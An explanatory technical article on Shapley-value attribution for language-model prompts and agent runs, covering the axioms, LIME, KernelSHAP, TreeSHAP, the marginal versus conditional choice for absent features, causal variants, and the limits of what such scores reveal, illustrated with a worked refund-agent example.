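# Shapley-style attribution for prompts and reasoning steps: what the scores can and cannot say about a model's decision

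## What an attribution score divides, and how it is computed

Shapley-style attribution explains one output of a model by dividing it among its inputs. Each input gets a number, and the numbers add up to a fixed total. The rule for dividing comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share a group's payoff among its members. Researchers later applied it to predictive models, where the family of methods has been called SHAP since 2017, and then to large language models. For language models, the inputs may be phrases in a prompt, sentences of the model's own reasoning, or events in an agent's run.

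A large language model continues a text called the prompt, which usually consists of standing instructions from whoever runs the model, followed by a user's message. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning step is about one sentence of this text. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system and reading their results before it continues. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including all messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and observations, and judges success or failure over the whole sequence.

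An attribution method divides a number, not a sequence, so someone must first choose one output, the decision, and express it as a number. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may issue refunds, and its prompt contains three phrases: "keep customers happy" (A), "you may refund small orders" (B) and "be concise" (C). A customer complains, the agent issues a refund, and the shop's manager wants to know which phrase was responsible. The decision is the refund, and the obvious number is its probability.

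### Turning a decision into a number

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, therefore treats the model as a classifier. In its example, the model is asked "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and gives the token "No" a probability of about 36 percent. That probability, or its logarithm, can serve as the number to explain. The probability of a longer response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Some closed models do not report probabilities, but an analyst can run the same prompt many times and count how often the model grants a refund. This takes more model calls and leaves sampling error. After 100 runs, an estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05.

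Free text can be scored in other ways. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) mentions scoring the sentiment of the output, but its experiments measure how similar each output is to the one the full prompt produced. The attribution scores then explain that similarity rather than the agent's decision. The instruction "Be concise" could receive a large score because it changes the wording of the reply a great deal, even if it has no effect on the refund.

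Even a plain probability can be measured on more than one scale. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, while its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), can take any value. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses log-odds because a formula that adds up contributions can also produce any value. However, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the scores then describe changes in log-odds, which are further from the model's final decision than its probabilities are.

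### Coalitions and the Shapley value

A feature is any unit that receives a score. A coalition is a subset of the features, taken as present while the others are absent. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The problem is to decide how much of the profit each employee should get, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

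A language model is not yet a game of this kind, because nobody has stated what it means for a phrase to stay at home. The value function does this. It gives the decision's number for every coalition, and so it has to include a rule for absence: delete the phrase, put a neutral one in its place, or average over plausible substitutes (a choice that matters most when features are correlated). Write $v(S)$ for the number that belongs to coalition $S$, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

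$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S}\frac{1}{n\,\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum covers every coalition without $i$. A coalition $S$ has $|S|$ members, and $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size without $i$. The square bracket is the change in the decision when $i$ joins $S$. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the decision when it joins, taken over all possible orders. In *SAVOIR* (2026), the players are utterances in a dialogue, and an utterance with a high value tends to improve the outcome whichever others are already in place.

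Only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the difference between the value with every feature and the value with none. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every coalition. The null player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the value. Additivity requires that when one value is the sum of two others, each feature's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the parts. For example, if the manager scores full refunds and partial refunds separately, each phrase's score for "any refund" must equal its two scores added together. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already rules out any share for null players.

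Shapley's original statement set the value of the empty coalition, which has no players, at zero. A language model with an empty prompt still produces output, so Naudot and colleagues measure everything relative to the model's behaviour when no features are present. They also found that the scores can miss the total if the analyst samples the model afresh each time a coalition's value is needed. In the sum behind the efficiency axiom, every intermediate coalition appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and two separate samples give different numbers that don't cancel. Storing one result per coalition and reusing it restores the sum, but the stored results are still noisy, so individual scores may be wrong even when they add up exactly.

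The axioms don't help decide what "absent" should mean. Chen and colleagues stress that they hold relative to the game, meaning the value function, and every choice of value function yields scores that satisfy all of them. Some coalitions may also not make sense. For example, a prompt that contains "be concise" is unlikely to also contain "answer at length". *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) handles such exclusive alternatives by averaging only over the prompts that could include a given component, with adjusted weights.

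### The refund example

Suppose the shop's analyst runs the agent with every combination of the three phrases. The refund probability is 0.1 with none of them, 0.2 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with A and B together. Adding C never changes it. The prompt as written therefore raises the probability by 0.8, and that rise is what the scores divide. Three phrases can arrive in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
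|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages sum to 0.8, as efficiency demands.

Leave-one-out, a method that takes less compute, removes one phrase at a time from the full prompt and records the drop in probability. The probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without A and to 0.2 without B, and does not change without C, so the scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0. They sum to 1.2, which is 0.4 more than the total to be divided. This excess equals the interaction between A and B, meaning their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects (0.1 for A and 0.3 for B). Removing either phrase eliminates the interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice. Naudot and colleagues prove the general result that leave-one-out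 can violate efficiency. They give a starker example in which two features achieve nothing alone and 1 together, so each gets a score of 1.

The same example shows why the axioms allow only one set of scores. Measured from the baseline of 0.1, the refund game is the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth 0.1 whenever A is present, the second is worth 0.3 whenever B is present, and the third is worth 0.4 only when both are. A gets the 0.1 and B gets the 0.3 by the null-player and efficiency axioms. Each gets 0.2 from the third game by symmetry and efficiency. Additivity then gives A a total of 0.3 and B a total of 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) generalizes this argument by showing that any value function can be built from all-or-nothing games like these in exactly one way, and that the axioms determine the scores in each game.

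The symmetry axiom assigns half of the 0.4 to each phrase, and no measurement of the agent supports that split. Any two phrases with a joint effect of 0.4 would get the same split. One could just as well think of A as a motive and B as a permission, with the 0.4 belonging to the pair.

How much of the rise counts as joint also depends on the scale. In probabilities, the joint part is half the rise, 0.4 out of 0.8. In log probabilities, it is only about 5 percent. A doubles the probability when it comes first (0.1 to 0.2) and multiplies it by 2.25 when B is already present (0.4 to 0.9), so the two phrases look almost independent. In log-odds, the joint part is 41 percent. The division also depends on the starting point. If the manager regards B as settled policy and asks only about changes to a prompt that already contains it, the rise to explain is 0.5 and all of it goes to A. Sarpong and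 Commey show the same dependence on the starting point with a model that multiplies two inputs, and rightly say that each division is valid for its own comparison.

The Banzhaf value is an alternative to the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight instead of averaging over orders of arrival. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used it to score a prompt split into four fields, running all 16 subsets with log-probabilities as the payoff. For the refund prompt, both values give the same scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0. With three or more interacting features, they generally differ, and the Banzhaf scores need not sum to the total.

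### Surrogates, and how LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP get their scores

Sixteen subsets are easy to evaluate, but the number doubles with every added feature. Twenty features give about a million subsets, each of which may need many runs. To reduce the work, an analyst can sample orders of arrival at random and average over those, or fit a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the original system's outputs and from which scores can be read directly.

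In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that six existing explanation methods all used the same simple surrogate, a constant plus one number for each feature present. For the refund agent, with Shapley values as the numbers, the surrogate is 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.5B + 0C, where each letter is 1 if the phrase is in the prompt and 0 if not. This formula is exactly right for the empty prompt and the full one, so the scores add up correctly, but it is wrong for two of the four combinations of A and B. It predicts 0.4 for A alone, when the true figure is 0.2, and 0.6 for B alone, when the true figure is 0.4.

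The older method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It switches parts of an input on and off at random, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results. Altered versions closer to the original input get more weight in the fit, since the formula only has to hold near that input. In one demonstration, they used LIME to explain a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, the explanation picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class.

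LIME's scores depend on how fast the weight falls off with distance. Suppose that in the refund example the weight halves for each missing phrase, A or B. The best-fitting line then gives A about 0.37 and B about 0.57, which is between the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores. A steeper fall-off moves them closer to the leave-one-out scores. The line also predicts a refund probability of 0.86 for the full prompt, compared with the agent's actual 0.9, and minus 0.08 for the empty prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the misfit on the altered samples and reporting it.

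KernelSHAP keeps the regression and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the coefficients come out as Shapley values, and proved that for $M$ features a coalition $z$ with $|z|$ members needs the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition. The infinite weight acts as a hard constraint that forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both, which gives the guarantee about the sum. Among the other coalitions, the weights favour very small and very large ones. With ten features, each coalition of one or nine has weight 0.1, while each coalition of five has weight 1/700. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) gives the usual intuition that the algorithm learns more when features are isolated. A phrase's effect is easy to see when it appears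 alone or is the only one missing.

In the refund example, C can be left out because it gets zero either way. The constraints fix the constant at 0.1 and require the scores of A and B to sum to 0.8. The two remaining coalitions, A alone and B alone, would by themselves give scores of 0.1 and 0.3, which fall 0.4 short of that sum. Because these coalitions have equal weight, the least-squares fit splits the shortfall evenly, which again gives 0.3 and 0.5. With many features, KernelSHAP runs only a sample of coalitions, so its output is an estimate of the Shapley values.

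TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction, and a tree ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) send all coalitions through a tree at once, tracking what share of them goes down each branch. They keep separate counts for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. Additivity then lets them sum the scores over the trees. The running time grows with the square of the trees' depth and no longer doubles with each feature; a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat absent features differently. When a test concerns an absent feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches, weighting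 each by the share of training examples that went that way, while the interventional version fills in values from a set of reference cases. The two versions give different scores when features are correlated.

TreeSHAP works only on tree models, so applying it to a language model requires a surrogate, a tree ensemble fitted to the language model's behaviour. The scores it computes are exact for the surrogate, regardless of how well the surrogate imitates the language model.

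### Where the surrogate's data come from

Two surrogates can have the same form and produce identical charts but be fitted to very different evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sentences from the text given to a model, run the model on each shortened version and record how likely the original response still is. They fit their surrogate to the results of these ablations, so each data point measures the effect of a deliberate change to the input.

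Chaduvula and colleagues fit a surrogate to past runs of an airline customer-service agent. They had another language model label each run's log for faults, such as losing track of the state of the task, and trained a simple classifier to predict success from these labels, a kind of heuristic feature. They did not remove anything from the runs. They conclude that the SHAP scores show which labels drive the classifier's predictions, "not what caused a specific run to fail".

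Suppose the shop running the refund agent has only ever used two prompt templates, one with both A and B and one with neither, and its logs show refund rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A surrogate that gives A the whole 0.8 difference fits these logs perfectly, but so does one that gives it all to B, and so does the 0.3 and 0.5 split. The fitting software will return one of them, and more logs from the same two templates can't show whether it is right. Running the agent with each phrase alone, enough times to estimate a refund rate, would determine the right split. Logs can also mix a phrase's effect with the effects of the conditions it was used in. If the shop used B only in its discount store, where refunds were common anyway, B's score would include the store's effect.

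Ablation may produce prompts that no one would write, and the model's responses to them may not be of interest. This weakness concerns which experiment to run, whereas past runs often contain no experiment at all.

### Three questions behind one score

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that after-the-fact explanations address several questions, including why a decision came out as it did and how it could have come out differently. They also observe that these explanations can mislead. Someone who sees "B: 0.5" on a chart could be asking any of the following questions.

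If the software computed the scores correctly, they show what the surrogate uses. Phrase B accounts for 0.5 of the surrogate's prediction, measured from its baseline. That describes the surrogate's formula and is useful for debugging it. It describes the language model only to the extent that the formula matches the model's behavior, which someone has to check on prompts that were not used to fit the formula.

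A manager usually wants to know what would change the model's output, and finding out requires running the model. Even exact Shapley values, computed from real ablations rather than a surrogate, don't answer this question well. Deleting B from the full prompt lowers the refund probability by 0.7, and adding B to an empty prompt raises it by 0.3. B's Shapley value of 0.5 is the average of the two, and neither edit changes the probability by that amount. The leave-one-out score gives the effect of deleting one phrase, but a manager who may delete several needs the table of coalitions. Sarpong and Commey distinguish more broadly between attribution and causal effect. They note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal only under assumptions that people seldom state. Chen and colleagues add that an analyst who does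 intervene changes the values that enter the computer, not the things those values stand for. Deleting "you may refund small orders" shows how the agent reacts to a different text, but not what would happen if the shop changed its policy and customers heard about it.

A Shapley value computed from a model's inputs and outputs cannot show what happened inside the model, because two models that compute the same function should receive the same scores. Sarpong and Commey call this implementation invariance and list it among the desirable properties of an attribution method. Suppose one refund agent checks for permission first and only then weighs the customer's mood, while another blends both phrases into a general impression of leniency. If their refund probabilities agree for every coalition, their scores agree too, despite the different mechanisms. Valencia-Clavijo respects this limit, reporting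 shifts in the model's answers and the contributions of prompt fields without making any claim about internal computation. The manager can't fill the gap simply by reading the agent's chain of thought, because it is the model's own report and, as Chaduvula and colleagues warn, can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour.

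## Proofs about correlated features

The analyst could score the refund agent's phrases by leaving some out and running the agent again. But a model that predicts a patient's risk from age, weight and blood pressure cannot run without the patient's weight, so the analyst has to substitute a number. Researchers developed most of the theory of absent features on models like this, and it relies mainly on two rules for choosing that number.

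A marginal value function draws the missing values at random from the data, without regard to the features that are present. A conditional value function draws only values that are likely given the present ones. For a model $f$ and a coalition $S$, write $x_S$ for the values of the present features and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the absent ones. With $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the two rules are

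$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) mentions a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Suppose the person is ten years old and the licence entry is absent. The conditional rule always fills in "no licence". The marginal rule fills in "licence" as often as it occurs in the whole data set, so some of the model's inputs describe ten-year-olds with licences. Many papers call marginal scores "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional scores "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region where real data lie.

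For each rule, exactly one set of scores satisfies the four axioms, but the axioms do not favour either rule. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list further variants, including retraining the model on every subset of features and taking absent values from one fixed reference case. They argue that the results differ so much that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. They prefer the fixed reference case and prove a uniqueness result for it, but someone still has to choose the case, and the choice can be arbitrary. In an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, the reference case is all zeros, and a man's sex gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model and the man are the same.

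The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones, but the rules differ if the features are correlated.

### One model, two sets of scores

Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

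Three of the four coalitions have the same value under both rules. The value is 0, the average output, when neither input is present. It is 1 when both are present, and also when only $x_1$ is present, because the output is then 1 whatever value replaces the other input.

The rules part ways when only $x_2$ is present and the model needs a value for $x_1$. The marginal rule draws $x_1$ from its whole distribution, whose mean is 0, so the value is 0. The conditional rule needs the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2=1$. For normal variables with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, covariance $\sigma_{12}$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$ of the second, this is

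$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]=\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}(x_2-\mu_2)=0+\frac{0.8}{1}(1-0)=0.8.$$

Two inputs can join in two orders:

| Order of joining | Marginal: x₁ adds | Marginal: x₂ adds | Conditional: x₁ adds | Conditional: x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
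| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Rozenfeld derives a general formula for linear models with two standardized inputs. For this model, with correlation $\rho$ between the inputs, the formula gives conditional scores of $x_1-\rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$, which again come to 0.6 and 0.4.

If $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ is 2.5, the conditional scores are 0 and 1, so the formula attributes the whole prediction to $x_2$, which the model ignores. This combination is unusual but plausible, since about one in twenty cases with $x_2=2.5$ has an $x_1$ of 1 or less.

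In the conditional game, a nonzero score for $x_2$ does not violate the null player axiom, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The axiom requires a zero score only for an input that never changes the game's value, and $x_2$ changes the value when it joins first. Critics of the conditional game want the stronger property that an input the model never uses scores zero. Of the two rules, only the marginal one guarantees that.

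### The case for marginal scores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) builds on the distinction between things in the world and the numbers that enter the computer. A patient's weight may affect their blood pressure, but typing a new number into the weight field does not change the entry for blood pressure. Only the causal effect of the entries on the output matters for explaining the model.

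To find the effect of some entries, one sets them by hand and lets the rest vary as usual. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, this is an intervention, and the average output under it equals the marginal value function. Observing that an entry has some value is different, because the observation is also evidence about the other entries. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional rule credits a feature with the effects of features correlated with it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and approximated them with marginal ones for convenience. By this argument, the marginal averages were correct, and attempts to improve on the approximation were mistaken.

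Janzing and colleagues' argument is stronger than their experiments. They compared marginal and conditional scores with the "true" contributions in linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and the marginal scores came closer. But they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is exactly its marginal Shapley value, so the conditional scores could not have come closer.

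Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who must check that a model doesn't use some attribute could see a sizeable conditional score and wrongly conclude that it does. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients that used three of the ten available features, and the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

Conditional scores are also hard to compute. The obvious method averages the model's output over patients who share the fixed values, but few patients share an exact blood measurement. If all of a patient's values are unique in the data, fixing any of them leaves only that patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that tiny random noise in the data would be enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then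 depend on what counts as near. In their survey, Chen and colleagues see more promise in training a second model to fill in the missing values or to predict the averages directly. But nobody knows the true conditional averages outside artificial data, so it is hard to tell how good those estimates are.

### The case for conditional scores

The best-known defence of conditional scores starts with the unrealistic inputs that the marginal rule gives a model. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten digit with some of its pixels replaced by pixels from other digits. The resulting images don't resemble any digit. A classifier hasn't learned to classify such images, but its outputs for them enter every marginal score.

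They tested the consequences on an outlier detector. Each of 10,000 artificial cases consisted of twenty noisy readings of one hidden switch. In 99 percent of the cases, all the readings reflected the same switch position. In the rest, the first five reflected the opposite position from the other fifteen. The detector classified every case correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those first five readings. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional scores failed far less often. Marginal scores did worse because combining readings from cases with opposite switch positions creates new outliers, and the marginal averages include many of them.

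This is about the hardest test for the marginal rule, because an outlier detector is designed to react to unnatural combinations. A model that only adds up separate effects would not have this problem, but language models are not additive, and the refund agent's two phrases already interact.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for relying on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks stayed similar. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure, because two models that treat people the same way have the same bias. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is accurate, because the adjusted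 network makes little use of the entry for sex. Both are partly right, but a reader who took the zero to mean that men and women receive similar predictions would be wrong.

Frye and colleagues also clarify what conditional scores measure. They trained a model to predict from ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs, whether someone had taken LSD. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the features, and recorded how much accuracy each feature added. These gains matched the conditional scores of the original model. Conditional scores therefore measure how well a feature predicts the outcome, at least when the model is good, so they give little information about how one good model differs from another.

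A software method's name does not show which kind of score it produces. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is supposed to approximate conditional averages, but in the LSD experiment its scores roughly followed the marginal ones. A tree also stores no information about a feature it never splits on, so this method would give the ignored input in the two-input example a score of zero.

### Which question the score should answer

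Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is right in general. Their first example is a bank's model that predicts loan defaults. Rejected applicants want to know what would change the model's prediction, so Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was to be expected, because marginal scores describe the effect of changing one entry while leaving the others alone. A real applicant who pays off a debt, however, may change several entries at once.

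Their second example is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, including some that matter. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit within each group. Biologists choosing genes for further tests do not care which gene in a group the model happened to pick.

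A different linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend marginal scores for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to understand the model itself.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more critical in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, calling the choice a "catch-22". One of their examples against the marginal rule is a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column at random produces rows where it no longer equals that product, and the model's output on those rows has no bearing on any real case.

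They prove that under the conditional rule, adding a redundant feature can change every feature's score. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips coded as +1 or −1, the model multiplies them, and both came up +1. Neither flip is informative alone, so each gets half of the output of 1. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The conditional scores become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, although the model's predictions have not changed. If B is a protected attribute and C is a seemingly harmless proxy, two fairness audits of the same model will produce different scores if only one of them includes C.

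Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of rule should depend on the question. This is mostly persuasive, but the conditional Shapley value is still an odd answer to either question. In the two-input example, someone who knows only $x_2$ should expect an output of 0.8, and someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing from $x_2$. The score of 0.4 is only an average of these two cases, like B's 0.5 in the refund example.

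### Adding causal order

When an analyst knows why two features are correlated, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses this knowledge to restrict the orders in which features join. For example, if age affects education, age has to join before education. This method gives up the symmetry axiom, which gives two equally informative features equal credit even when one causes the other, but keeps the other three axioms. The analyst doesn't need to know the whole causal structure, because features whose causal order is unknown can still join in any order.

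The restriction can change which feature ranks highest. Frye and colleagues applied it to a model of the census data, placing age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional score when all orders counted, but it had the largest score when it had to come early, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to colorectal cancer prognosis. Van de Wiel and colleagues explain that removing the genes from such a model often barely hurts its predictions, because disease stage already carries much of the same information. A researcher might then conclude that the genes are irrelevant even though they are an early cause. With genes G, disease stage D and confounders C, requiring G to precede D leaves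 three of the six possible orders (GDC, GCD and CGD). In their simulations, this restriction made the genes clearly more important. They also argue that causal order makes sense only with conditional scores. The two-input example supports this, because its marginal scores are 1 and 0 in either order, so restricting the order would not change them.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, changes the value function instead. It can keep all orders, but it fills in absent features with the values they would take if someone intervened on the present ones in the real world. Raising $x_2$ then affects $x_1$ only if $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$. The two methods give these scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example:

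| Assumed reason for the correlation | Asymmetric scores | Causal scores, all orders |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| A hidden common cause | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with every row, so these data cannot tell the analyst which one to use.

Averaging the first two rows of asymmetric scores gives 0.6 and 0.4, the ordinary conditional scores. Rozenfeld proves that this holds for any model with two inputs and considers it a decisive objection to the conditional rule, because anyone who uses the rule implicitly assumes that each feature causes the other and averages the two cases. The objection holds against anyone who reads the scores as effects. It has less force if the scores are read, as Frye and colleagues present them, only as descriptions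 of what one feature reveals about another.

These methods require the user to know how the features are causally related. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, give an algorithm for asymmetric scores that needs a causal graph, from which it draws permissible orders, and a way to sample the absent features given the present ones. They warn against taking the graph from a Bayesian network, a common statistical model with arrows between variables, because its arrows need not stand for causes. Shapley Flow also needs a causal graph, since it places scores on the graph's arrows. Chen and colleagues, in their survey, consider such graphs unknown in the vast majority of applications. Kumar and colleagues count it as a serious limitation that the scores are sensitive to how much the user claims to know.

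### How unnatural inputs allow misleading explanations

Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data, and one model outputs the first while another outputs the second. The models give the same output on all real data, but the marginal scores for the two inputs are 1 and 0 in the first model and 0 and 1 in the second. This difference comes entirely from combinations of inputs that never occur.

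A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom by building a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves fairly on the artificial mixtures that an explanation method uses. The marginal scores then reflect the fair behaviour. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built such models and obtained explanations that made the models look fair. Ordinary accuracy tests will not detect this because they contain only real cases.

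Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that someone can manipulate both kinds of score, including conditional ones, through inputs that rarely occur. They propose multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the resulting scores explain this product rather than the model. They construct a model that depends only on $x_1$, but multiplying by the density cancels that dependence exactly, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero.

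Taufiq and colleagues prefer to set the present features by hand, as in the marginal rule, and then discard every combination outside a region of realistic inputs. This blocks the manipulation, but it again gives some credit to unused features. Suppose that in the two-input example a pair counts as realistic only if its two values differ by less than 1. When $x_2=1$ is present alone, the rule draws $x_1$ from between 0 and 2, with an average of about 0.72. The scores become 0.64 and 0.36, close to the conditional ones. A wider region would move them back towards 1 and 0, and the analyst has to choose the width.

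### What this means for prompts

Deleting a phrase is the fixed reference case with an empty string as the reference. Like the marginal rule, it ignores the rest of the prompt, so the result can be unnatural for some phrases. The refund agent's prompt is still ordinary without "be concise". But suppose the prompt also contains "a small order is one under 50 dollars". Deleting "you may refund small orders" then leaves a definition with no purpose, and nobody would write such a prompt. The score for the permission will depend on whether the agent infers from the definition that the shop allows refunds on small orders.

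A conditional rule would fill the gap with a likely phrase, perhaps one written by another language model. Given the definition of a small order, that model might often restore the permission. Removing the permission would then seem to matter little, and part of its credit would go to the definition. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence. A paraphrase keeps the prompt natural, but it also preserves the meaning, so the comparison measures the effect of the wording, not of the permission.

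The shop with two templates uses phrases A ("keep customers happy") and B (the refund permission) only together, so they are perfectly correlated. If each template accounts for half of the prompts, the average refund rate is 0.5. The rate for a prompt with both phrases is 0.9, which leaves a rise of 0.4 to divide between them. Because the presence of either phrase implies the other, the conditional rule gives each 0.2. The analyst can compute these scores from the logs without running the agent, but they would be the same if the agent ignored A completely.

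The marginal rule needs the refund rates for A alone and B alone, which were 0.2 and 0.4 in the earlier experiment. The average refund rate is 0.55 with A present and B filled in half the time, and 0.65 with B present and A filled in half the time. The scores are 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B. If the agent ignored A, they would be 0 and 0.4. The marginal rule therefore gives the two agents different scores, but calculating them requires results from prompts that the shop has never used.

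That is a good reason for a manager who wants to edit the prompt to run them, as long as each one reads like something a person could have written. If a phrase makes no sense without its neighbour, the analyst can treat the pair as a single feature, as van de Wiel and colleagues do with thousands of gene measurements. The pair then gets one score, which is not divided between the two phrases.

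## Proofs of what no attribution score can guarantee

The manager can draw false conclusions from Shapley values even if the analyst has settled on a value function, measured every coalition accurately and computed the values without error. Several researchers have proved this for broad classes of models.

### How the output responds to a change

The refund agent's prompt might define a small order as one under 50 dollars, and the manager might want to know whether a limit of 55 dollars would lead to more refunds. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who relies only on the scores to answer questions like this may do no better than guessing.

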